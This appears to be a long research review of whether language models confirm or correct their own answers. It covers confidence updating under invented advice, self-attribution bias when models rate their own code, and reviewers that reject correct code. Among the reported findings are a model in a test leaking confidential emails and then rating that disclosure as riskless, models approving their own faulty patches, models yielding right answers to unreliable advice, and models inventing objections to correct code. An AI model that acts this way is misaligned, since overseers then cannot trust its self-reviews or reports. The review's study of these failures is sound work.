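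d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right answers accepted, and F is the share of wrong answers accepted. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. A checker that accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has a sensitivity (d′) of about 2 and a bias (c) of 0. One that accepts 98% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has almost the same sensitivity, but its c is about −1, so it leans towards accepting answers. Gemma had a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −1.34, so it could partly tell its right answers from its wrong ones but leaned heavily towards accepting both.

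Kumaran and colleagues then planted wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one plausible wrong answer, one that was on topic but clearly wrong, and one from an unrelated subject. This time every answer, including Gemma's own, was labeled "The candidate's answer".

| Source of the wrong answers | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
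| Gemma's own errors | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 |
| Planted, plausible | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 |
| Planted, clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 |
| Planted, unrelated | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 |

Gemma accepted its own errors almost twice as often as plausible planted ones, although the prompt didn't indicate which were its own. A figure caption in the paper describes this tendency to approve answers as specific to those the model generated, while the main discussion attributes it to the difficulty of judging the answer. The second explanation fits the experiment better, because the tendency also weakened steadily from plausible planted answers to unrelated ones, and Gemma had written none of these.

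The two kinds of error also came from different questions. Gemma's own errors were, by definition, on questions it had got wrong, but most of the planted errors were on questions it had answered correctly. When Gemma replaced a planted answer, its new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time, compared with only about a third of the time when it replaced one of its own errors. The gap between 59% and 31% therefore reflects what Gemma knew more than whose answer it was. A fairer comparison would plant errors only on questions that the model gets wrong.

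Even so, Gemma rejected 32% of its own errors in the main experiment. It had always written its most likely next word, so it would have given the same wrong answers if asked afresh. The knowledge that let it reject these errors had not been enough to prevent them. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to human memory, where people who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

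Researchers found a likely source inside Gemma for its ability to reject some of its own wrong answers. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at the line break after its answer, before it had read the request to check that answer. Given one wrong answer that Gemma later accepted and one that it later rejected, the classifier ranked the two correctly about 96% of the time. Ranking them by the probability Gemma had assigned to the words of each answer did little better than chance.

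Kumaran and colleagues showed that activity at the line break can influence the verdict. Scrambling the answer inside the model cut d′ from 1.17 to 0.09 on a set of 1,000 questions, and restoring the normal activity at the line break alone raised it to 0.89.

These results rule out the simplest version of the view, in which checking an answer is just attempting the question again. The check is a separate judgement of the finished answer, but it still depends on the model's knowledge and fails most often on questions where that knowledge is weakest.

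### What repeated ignorance can't explain

The models in Tsui's experiments corrected far more of the planted errors when the only change was moving the answer from the model's own turn to the user's message. If they had missed the errors because they didn't know the answers were wrong, moving the answers shouldn't have helped. They had the same knowledge both times, so something about the answer's place in the conversation must have affected whether they used it.

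The tendency to repeat errors also cannot explain why a model would approve incompatible answers. Jin and colleagues examined 255 cases in which Phi-4-Multimodal had approved an answer and a second attempt had produced a different one. When shown each answer as the proposed one, the model approved both in 73% of cases. For 68 of the questions, one answer was "yes" and the other was "no", and the model approved both 93% of the time. A checker that compared each proposal with its own view would have rejected one of them. The model seems generally inclined to approve answers, which would make it more likely to accept any wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

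The argument from position applies best to errors that a model can correct, such as the ones Tsui planted, because most of the small models' natural errors stayed uncorrected even after they were moved.

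## How the second prompt changes the rate

When a user questions a model's answer, the model's input usually contains both that answer and the user's doubt. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues varied the two separately in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, a July 2025 preprint. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in 2026, but the figures below come from the preprint.

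### One question in 36 versions

In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities. Each question had two options, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. Gemma answered with a single letter and no reasoning, and got about 76% of such questions right.

The researchers then gave Gemma the question again, with either its first answer or "xx" in its place. The new prompt also described an adviser, a second model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer, chose the other option or had its answer replaced by "xx". The prompt said that Gemma could change its answer and asked for a final answer. The researchers made up the adviser, including its accuracy and answers.

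Gemma answered every question in 36 versions, one for each combination of two ways of displaying the first answer, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy. Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they would remember their earlier answers. A model's only record of an earlier exchange is the text in its prompt.

The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first. The figure for a hidden answer with no advice is an estimate from the published averages.

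| Advice | Answer visible | Answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about 12% |
| Agreeing | 0% | near 0% |
| Opposing | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Average | 13.1% | 32.5% |

When Gemma could see its first answer and received no advice, it kept every answer, including the roughly one quarter that were wrong. No result so far better fits the view that models almost always confirm their first answers. But the prompt only gave Gemma the option to change its answer, with no instruction to check it. When researchers directly asked a larger Gemma model whether its trivia answers were correct, it rejected 32% of the wrong ones.

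The 12% is a baseline for how often Gemma changes its answer when it answers again in a slightly different prompt. When Gemma could see its first answer, it made none of these changes. When it received opposing advice, seeing its first answer lowered the rate of change by 46 percentage points. Gemma still responded to the advice when its first answer was visible, and changed more answers when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher.

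The averages of 13.1% and 32.5% mean little on their own because they depend on the mix of advice the researchers chose. The average for visible answers would have been 39.2% if all the advice had been opposing, and zero if none had been.

### How far the advice should have moved the model

Changing an answer after opposing advice is often sensible. If the adviser is always right, the model should switch every time. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared Gemma with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

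They measured Gemma's confidence by the probability it gave to the letter of its first answer, adjusted to match how often such answers were right. Write p for that confidence and r for the adviser's stated accuracy. After opposing advice, confidence in the first answer should be

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

Suppose Gemma's confidence is 0.80 and the adviser, who is right 70% of the time, disagrees. The chance that Gemma is right and the adviser wrong is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24. The chance that Gemma is wrong and the adviser right is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. Gemma should therefore lower its confidence to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, and keep its answer.

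When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, on average. If that ratio applied to this example, confidence would fall by 0.43 instead of 0.17, leaving it at 0.37, and Gemma would change its answer. This is only an illustration, because the ratio varied from case to case. Cases in which the ideal change is tiny can also inflate an average of ratios.

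Gemma's switching points are easier to interpret. Under Bayes' rule, a model should switch its answer after opposing advice only if the adviser's stated accuracy exceeds the model's confidence. The table compares that limit with the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time, again with its answer hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
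|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-choice question is no better than a coin toss, a fact included in the prompt. Its disagreement should have had no effect, but Gemma still usually gave up its answer when its initial confidence was 0.77 or lower.

Seeing the first answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 0.21, although it gave the model no new evidence about the city. After Kumaran and colleagues subtracted this boost, opposing advice still moved confidence 2.0 times as far as it should have. In the example, confidence would rise by 0.21 and fall by 0.34. Gemma would keep its answer with a confidence of 0.67, close to the ideal 0.63.

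The two errors therefore partly cancel out when a model can see its answer and an adviser disagrees with it. On average, Gemma's final confidence was 0.21 too high when its answer was visible and it got no advice. It was 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed. When the answer was visible and the adviser disagreed, it was only 0.09 too high.

Agreeing advice moved confidence by about the right amount, 1.1 times the ideal when the answer was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this rules out simple sycophancy, which they would expect to exaggerate the effect of both agreement and disagreement. But confidence can't rise above 1, which limits how much a model can overreact to agreement. In the example, agreeing advice should raise confidence from 0.80 to 0.90, so even a jump to complete certainty would be only 1.9 times the ideal change. This limit may explain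 some of the asymmetry.

### One model can fit both views

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models. They gave GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, a harder version in which the two latitudes were closer together. OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed to measure o1-preview's confidence.

| Model | Changed under opposing advice, answer visible | Changed under opposing advice, answer hidden | Confidence change relative to ideal, answer hidden |
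|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.2% | 85.0% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.2% | 73.8% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 87.9% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 36.2% | 81.8% | not measured |

GPT-4o shows the apparent contradiction most clearly. It kept 99.3% of its answers when its answer was visible and it received no advice, but only 16.2% when the adviser disagreed. Whether GPT-4o looks stubborn or easily swayed therefore depends on which test a researcher runs.

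A confirmation rate depends on the second prompt as well as the model, which resolves much of the dispute between the first two views. A model can confirm nearly 100% of its answers without opposition and very few under opposition, and neither rate predicts the other. Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4o behaved almost identically when they saw their answers without advice, but when the adviser disagreed, GPT-4o changed its answer more than twice as often as Gemma.

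One exception was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On a division task, it changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%). The researchers concluded that the model couldn't follow the advice and did not take the analysis further.

### Why a visible answer is harder to give up

Gemma still processes the question when its first answer is visible, so copying alone does not explain the visible answer's effect. To test for copying, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task on which it made no mistakes. In some conversations they replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own right answer.

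The control is less informative about harder questions. Gemma could immediately identify the planted answer as wrong, but it couldn't judge latitudes with the same certainty. It might still rely on a visible answer when it can't produce the correct one.

Another possible explanation is that models give more weight to text in the prompt than to facts learned in training. The researchers put 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence was there as well as the first answer. Gemma still changed fewer answers when its first answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%). A preference for prompt text therefore can't fully explain the effect, although the preprint is inconsistent about whether the effect was smaller than in the main experiment.

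Finally, Kumaran and colleagues left the answer visible but told Gemma that it came from another model of similar size. Seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it: it changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. They conclude that the model sticks to an answer because it gave that answer itself.

This large effect supports the idea behind the third view, that authorship matters. But the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which gave Gemma a reason to discount the answer. The experiment didn't compare right answers with wrong ones, so it can't show whether Gemma was more lenient towards its own errors in particular.

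*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found a similar boost without an adviser. The researchers placed each of the four options from MMLU multiple-choice questions either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. Six open models then rated how likely the option was to be correct. Their confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher when the option was in their own turn, depending on how the researchers asked for the rating.

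The models hadn't chosen most of these options, so implicit authorship alone raised their confidence. The higher ratings were also less accurate, which suggests overconfidence in text from their own turn and not just distrust of the user. The effect varied widely. When the models rated their confidence in words, the difference was 42 points for Qwen3-4B but under 3 for Llama-3.1-70B.

### Told that an unseen answer was wrong

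Saying that one answer to a two-choice question is wrong reveals that the other is right, so a model can switch without knowing what it said before or thinking about the question. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) used the Second Chance game, a task that removes this shortcut.

A model first answers a set of questions, such as four-option multiple-choice science questions. It later sees each question again without its answer, along with a message that may be false: "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer." To follow the instruction, it has to work out which answer it would have given and avoid it.

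Some answers would change anyway because the prompt is different. Ackerman therefore ran a control in which the message was "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." If G is the share of answers changed in the game and N is the share changed in the control, the score is

(G − N) / (1 − N)

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the control and 50% in the game scores 0.30/0.80, or 37.5%. A model that always avoids its first answer scores 100%.

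Many of the models changed more answers in the game than in the control, and newer and larger ones generally did better. But Ackerman reports that even the best changed their answers only half as much as they should have. A model that guessed at random among four options would change its answer 75% of the time, and every model changed its answers much less often than that.

These models often repeated an answer after being told that it was wrong. They may simply have reached it again, as the fourth view would predict. They weren't stubbornly defending the answer, because they couldn't see it.

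When models changed their answers, they usually weren't guessing. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, covers four models whose answer probabilities were available. They switched to the option they had originally ranked second 44% to 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the other three. A more forceful instruction to change raised the share of changed answers only slightly, by 3.0 points on science questions and 4.4 on factual ones.

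It is unclear how many of the models predicted their earlier answers. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all of Ackerman's tests for ruling out other strategies on both sets of questions. Models were also more likely to change answers they had given with low confidence, as Gemma was when its answer was hidden, whereas a model that could predict its first answer should most easily avoid those it had given with high confidence.

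### Made-up advice and newer models

The adviser in the latitude experiment was much less reliable than stated in the prompts. It always chose the option Gemma had not chosen, so it was right only when Gemma was wrong, about 24% of the time. An ideal observer that believed the stated accuracy would also have been misled. The experiment therefore measures how models weigh evidence, not whether listening to advice improves their answers.

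The published rates under opposing advice also don't separate right first answers from wrong ones. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) did separate them, using advice from several other models. Models abandoned right answers when all the advisers were wrong more often than they corrected wrong answers when all the advisers were right. However, the wrong first answers came from harder questions, and the advisers gave no reasons that might have helped.

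In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), models adopted a wrong answer 22.6 points more often when it came with an argument about the question than when it came alone. The fictitious adviser gave only the letter of an answer, with no argument, so a persuasive but mistaken person could have a larger effect.

The findings seem to extend beyond two-choice questions. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts Gemma's behaviour on four-option trivia questions from its initial confidence, the advice and whether its answer was visible. The same model closely predicted Gemma's behaviour on four-option mathematics problems. This design has not been tested on free-text answers, which are more common in ordinary use.

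Even a strong recent model can abandon a right answer when it is simply asked for a final one. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) gave models questions about images that required spatial and physical reasoning, then asked for a final answer without showing them anyone else's. GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned a right answer on 12.8% of the questions, while the rates for Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 were indistinguishable from zero.

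Repeating the Bayesian comparison on reasoning models would require another way to measure confidence, because after a long reasoning trace these models often give their final answer a probability near 100%, whether or not it is right. Asking a model how confident it is isn't a good substitute. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Stated confidence can also fail to predict either one. In one example from *Geometric Parrots*, two models saw the same wrong answers from others, and one abandoned its right answer while the other kept it. Both reported a confidence of 0.99 before and after.

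## Whether models approve their own code

Code is useful for testing the four views because software tests can usually show whether an answer is right. The question also matters in practice because many developers ask a model to review code it wrote. A reviewer can run the code or only read it, and in most of the experiments below, it only reads the code.

### The same patch in three places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI write patches (changes to existing code) for real issues in open-source projects, taken from the SWE-bench benchmark. They picked issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be plausible. The models then rated the patches' correctness on a scale up to 10, and the projects' own tests showed which patches worked.

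The rating took place in one of three settings:

- *Fresh context.* The patch appears in the user's message, and nothing about its position suggests that the model wrote it.
- *Same turn.* The model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.
- *Next turn.* The patch stands in the model's previous turn, and the user then asks for a rating.

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two passing patches get 8 and 9 and two failing patches get 3 and 5. All four pairs of a passing and a failing patch are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. If the second failing patch gets 8.5 instead of 5, one of the four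 pairs is in the wrong order and the AUROC drops to 0.75. Random ratings would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn. This means that out of 100 pairs, the ratings put about one in the wrong order in a fresh context, eight in the next turn and eleven in the same turn.

The ratings rose mostly for patches that failed the tests and moved less for working patches. A uniform rise can't explain the drop, because adding a point to every rating leaves the order of the patches unchanged. A developer who uses the ratings to stop bad patches would therefore get the most misleading ratings on those patches.

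Khullar and colleagues also had models judge the security of patches the models had written. The test used only patches with a known security flaw, so every approval was a false acceptance. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared in the conversation as the model's own work. That multiple doesn't show how common approval was, since the rise could have been from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%. And because the set had no safe patches, the test couldn't show whether the models also became more likely to approve good code.

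### What raises the ratings

Khullar and colleagues tested whether models rate a patch differently when told who wrote it. In the fresh-context prompt, they told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about authorship. A model's average risk ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale across these conditions. Moving the patch into the model's own turn, which implies authorship without stating it, had a much larger effect.

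A difference of half a point out of ten is about the size of the effect that Chae and colleagues found when they labelled story selections as the model's own. The two studies describe their results differently, but both are compatible with a small effect of telling a model that the work is its own.

Position alone didn't explain the bias either. When the patch in a model's own turn came from a different model, the bias was much weaker and often disappeared. This rules out the simplest objection, that the fresh-context prompt just sounds harsher, because a harsher prompt would lower the ratings of all patches. Khullar and colleagues conclude that the models recognise their own output in some way.

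The result is a problem for developers, who often test a reviewing model on a fixed set of code from elsewhere. On such a set, the AUROC was 0.99 in both of the settings that had lowered it for a model's own patches. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the raters differed. GPT-5 rated its own patches, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. Better evidence comes from a grid in which several models rated their own and each other's patches. The bias was concentrated where models rated their own.

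As with Tsui's planted errors, a model lacking the same knowledge both times can't explain the difference, because only the position of the patch changed. This is the best evidence so far that models are more lenient towards their own *mistakes*, and not just towards their own work in general. It doesn't fit perfectly with the multiple-choice experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, where models became more confident in an option placed in their own turn even if they had never chosen it. The difference may arise because a patch has many features that could show a model it didn't write the patch, while a single letter has none.

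Khullar and colleagues varied how many reasoning tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use before rating a patch's risk. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias, though in some cases the bias weakened with longer traces. They suggest that a long trace may make the patch seem less like something the model has just produced.

### Computer actions and essays

The same study covers models that act on a computer. In one test, a model with access to a company's email could leak confidential documents, and it then rated the risk of its action. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but rated the same disclosure 0 when asked after the action. Such reversals were rare, but reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

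Another test used 200 prepared situations. Half were phishing or scam emails, and the rest were fake technical support, malware pop-ups and legitimate notifications. The models hadn't produced any of the actions they rated, yet their risk ratings still shifted when the actions appeared in the models' own turns. The finding that the bias depends on a model's own output therefore holds better for code than for other tasks.

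When an essay about an ethical dilemma appeared to be their own, models more often rated it less harmful than more harmful, and the shift was larger in the next turn. In multiple-choice tests, they raised their ratings of the option they had picked. On open-ended questions, the effect was modest and inconsistent.

These results come from short, simple exchanges. Khullar and colleagues didn't test long working sessions, in which a model may write and revise code for hours. They also left out cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action and cases where it replaced the action with a safer one. All ten models showed the bias in at least one test, but not in every test. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025.

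### Style instead of ownership

If models favour their own patches because they recognise them, they should be able to tell their own code from other code. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, showed five models one short Python function at a time and asked each model whether it had written the function. Accuracy, with the model's own functions and other functions weighted equally, was between 49% and 58% in every test, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5 was asked 1,668 times and never said it had written the function.

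A model might still favour familiar code even if it can't explain the preference. Barkhordar and Thapa therefore had models choose the better of two functions without telling them who wrote each one. Other models judged the same pairs, to show how often models that had written neither function would make the same choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the only clear self-preference, when its code was paired with DeepSeek-V3's. The table shows how often each judge chose Claude's function, first with the original code and then with both functions in a standard style.

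| Judge | Original code | Standard style |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.4% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.2% | 43.5% |

Claude chose its own function 11.8 points more often than Gemini did. Converting the functions to a standard style removed comments, type labels and docstrings (short descriptions at the start of a function) and gave local variables neutral names. This didn't change how many functions passed their tests, but Claude's preference relative to Gemini disappeared.

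Documentation explains most of the original gap. When only one of the two functions had a docstring, Claude chose that one 84% of the time. When it judged Gemini's code against DeepSeek's, so that neither function was its own, it still chose the documented one 76% of the time. Claude showed no preference for its own code over Gemini's, which is also documented. DeepSeek writes terse code and preferred the other model's function in every pairing.

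This doesn't contradict the results on patches. Barkhordar and Thapa ran every comparison in a fresh context, where Khullar and colleagues also found that ownership had little effect. The functions averaged 7 to 20 lines, most of the models were small, and the standard style made 72 of the Claude–DeepSeek pairs identical, so the study could have missed a preference of a few points. It does weaken the idea that models consciously identify their own code. A simple trained classifier could still tell most of the restyled functions apart, so the code contains signs of authorship that the models didn't use when asked.

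### Judges that approve too much

An earlier study of single verdicts, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), also found that models had little bias towards their own code. Eight models judged whether 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions were correct. The same models and human programmers had written the functions, and tests determined which were correct.

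Crupi and colleagues calculated a bias coefficient for each judge and author. It is the share of functions the judge accepted minus the share that passed the tests, so a positive number means the judge overrated the author's code. On Java, all eight judges overrated model-written code on average. Most overrated their own code no more than other models' code. GPT-4-turbo was the exception. Its coefficient was 0.41 for its own functions and 0.19 to 0.35 for those of the other seven models.

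The paper classes even GPT-4-turbo's tendency as negligible, based on an effect size called Cliff's delta. For yes/no verdicts, this is the difference between two acceptance rates, and anything below 0.148 counts as negligible. A judge could therefore accept its own code 14 percentage points more often than other code and still be classed as having a negligible bias. The comparison also mixes correct and incorrect code, so it doesn't measure an own-error excess.

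The judges underrated human code by the same coefficients, but this is partly an artefact of the sample. Crupi and colleagues kept only human functions that passed the tests, so a judge's coefficient for them can't rise above zero. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B accepted 79% of wrong Java functions and 82% of right ones, which suggests that it hardly considered correctness. Its coefficient was still 0.58 for its own code and −0.25 for human code, mainly because most of the model-written functions were wrong and all of the human ones were right. GPT-4-turbo may really be biased against human code, since it accepted only 53% of the human functions but 72% of all right functions. But that gap could also arise because some problems were harder and only the humans had solved them.

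The larger failing was that the judges couldn't reliably tell good code from bad. Even GPT-4-turbo, the best of them, accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions. In a sample of false acceptances from all eight judges, the most common reason was a bug the judge had overlooked (37%), followed by missing information about the surrounding code (32%) and ambiguous requirements (27%).

Planted bugs were much easier to catch, as planted errors had been for Gemma with trivia. Crupi and colleagues took functions that both GPT models had correctly accepted and made a small change that introduced a bug. Both models rejected at least 88% of the altered versions. But they also rejected many versions with a harmless change, such as a renamed variable or two swapped lines that didn't depend on each other. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of these harmless versions in Java and 36% in Python, so it may have caught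 some of the planted bugs just because it tends to reject odd-looking code.

### Reviews on GitHub

AI products now review each other's code, and their own, in public. On GitHub, a programmer or an AI agent proposes a change by opening a *pull request*, which others can review before it joins the project. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 that an AI product had written and an AI product had reviewed. The same product did both in 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269. (Some had both kinds of review.)

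Four products had enough reviews of both kinds to compare.

| Reviewer | Comments per request, other products' code | Comments per request, own product's code | Effect size (Cliff's delta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 | 0.14 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 | 0.27 |

Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q wrote 58% to 65% more comments on average when they reviewed their own product's code than when they reviewed another product's. The effect sizes are small or negligible because most pull requests received similar numbers of comments in both groups, and a minority of own-product requests with very many comments raised the averages. Cliff's delta measures effect size as the chance that a random own-product request has more comments than a random one from another product, minus the chance that it has fewer. If there were no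 ties, Copilot's delta of 0.15 would mean that the own-product request has more comments 57.5% of the time.

The number of comments doesn't show that these products are stricter with themselves, because it doesn't measure approval. A reviewer can leave eight remarks about naming and approve the change, or leave one remark about a serious bug and block it. Larger changes also tend to attract more comments, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb didn't match the two groups by size, programming language or project. They also don't know which changes contained bugs, so a comment could point to a real problem or be a false alarm.

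One product may use several models, and two products may share one, so a same-product review isn't necessarily a model reviewing itself. The data show that same-product reviews are common, but not how many bugs the reviewers let through.

### Crossing authors with reviewers

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how often ten recent models missed bugs in their own code and in each other's. They collected 109 wrong implementations of requested changes to Python projects from each model, and paired every one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them. The reviewers could run tests as well as read the code.

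| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Right code rejected | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
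| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |

The last column shows how often a reviewer both rejected the wrong version and accepted the right one. Claude Opus 5.5 performed best and did both for about one pair in five. If half of all submitted code were wrong, about 45% of the code it approved would be wrong.

Seven of the ten reviewers accepted at least 77% of wrong code, whoever wrote it. This looks like the constant confirmation that the first view describes. The three GPT models were much stricter, but only with other models' code. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of other models', a gap of 30 to 36 points. The gap was 15 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and about five points or less for the other six reviewers.

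The GPT models' excess approval of their own code is about twice the average that Jin and colleagues found with medical images, and again the reviewers weren't told whose work they were judging. The excess also extends to correct code, since the GPT models rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct implementations and 45% to 61% of other models'. This fits the fourth view better than the third. A model that interprets a vague request in one way will write code to match, and will later approve code based on the same interpretation. Coding style could also contribute, because Cuadron and Gupta didn't standardise it.

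The choice of code probably enlarged the excess. The code came from runs in which the model that wrote it had submitted it as finished. A model reviewing its own code was therefore repeating a judgement it had already made, while other reviewers were judging that code for the first time.

These results are far worse than the AUROC of 0.99 for patches in a fresh context. This may be partly because AUROC measures only the order of the ratings, whereas a verdict also depends on how high a rating the reviewer requires to accept the code. A lenient reviewer could rank code well and still accept nearly all of it. Leniency can't explain the results for GPT-6 Astra, which accepted about 40% of the wrong implementations and 42% of the right ones. The errors were probably also harder to find. Authors in this experiment could test their code before submitting it, so most of the obvious bugs were gone,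 while the models in Khullar and colleagues' study wrote each patch in a single attempt.

### Two models, four pairings

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each solve the same 116 programming problems, then review both its own solutions and the other model's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run anything, and had to return either the original program or a corrected one.

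| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | Pass rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% |

Codex fixed 64% of its own wrong drafts, so it didn't just confirm them. Claude fixed only 30% of its own, but Codex fixed no more of Claude's wrong drafts than Claude did. This is probably because Claude had already fixed its easier mistakes, since it spent more than twice as long on each first draft. The share fixed seems to have depended more on which drafts were reviewed than on whether the reviewer had written them.

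This test is small, with only ten wrong drafts from Claude, and some of the fixes were trivial. In one, the reviewer only removed formatting marks that had stopped the scoring software from reading the program. Unreadable answers similarly inflate measured self-correction elsewhere.

Different models seem to miss different bugs. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, of which a third were code and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models.

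Song also compared review in the original conversation with review in a fresh one and found almost no difference. The combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 27.1% in the original and 28.6% in the fresh one. However, Song had planted the errors, so the model was not reviewing its own mistakes, and Khullar and colleagues' results suggest there would be little bias in that case. The data are also questionable. The records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output, and Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files.

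### When reviewers reject right code

A reviewer that rejects everything never approves its own mistakes, so a low false acceptance rate means little without knowing how often the reviewer rejects correct code. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60% of incorrect implementations and 58% of correct ones. GPT-4-turbo also rejected many correct functions in the older study by Crupi and colleagues, 28% of those in Java and 54% of those in Python.

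On some tasks, reviewers that are good at finding bugs also reject a lot of correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for designing circuits. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones, depending on the model. These reviewers showed none of the reluctance to find fault that the first view predicts, and their results differ so much from Cuadron and Gupta's that no single rate can describe code review in general.

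Models often invent reasons for rejecting correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, sorted these reasons into categories. Some reviews added requirements that the task never stated, or raised extreme inputs that the task didn't mention or the code already handled. Others predicted crashes without evidence, or treated slow or untidy code as incorrect. In Crupi and colleagues' sample, a third of false rejections involved a hallucination, such as a complaint about a statement that didn't appear in the function.

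A false rejection does more damage when the reviewer can also rewrite the code. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it broke more than four working programs for each faulty one it repaired. In one case it replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed the tests. Xiang and colleagues had asked the reviewer to look for bugs and always return a complete program, which may have encouraged unnecessary changes. They suggest that reviewers first decide whether the code needs changing.

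## Whether the tendency holds in proofs, writing and images

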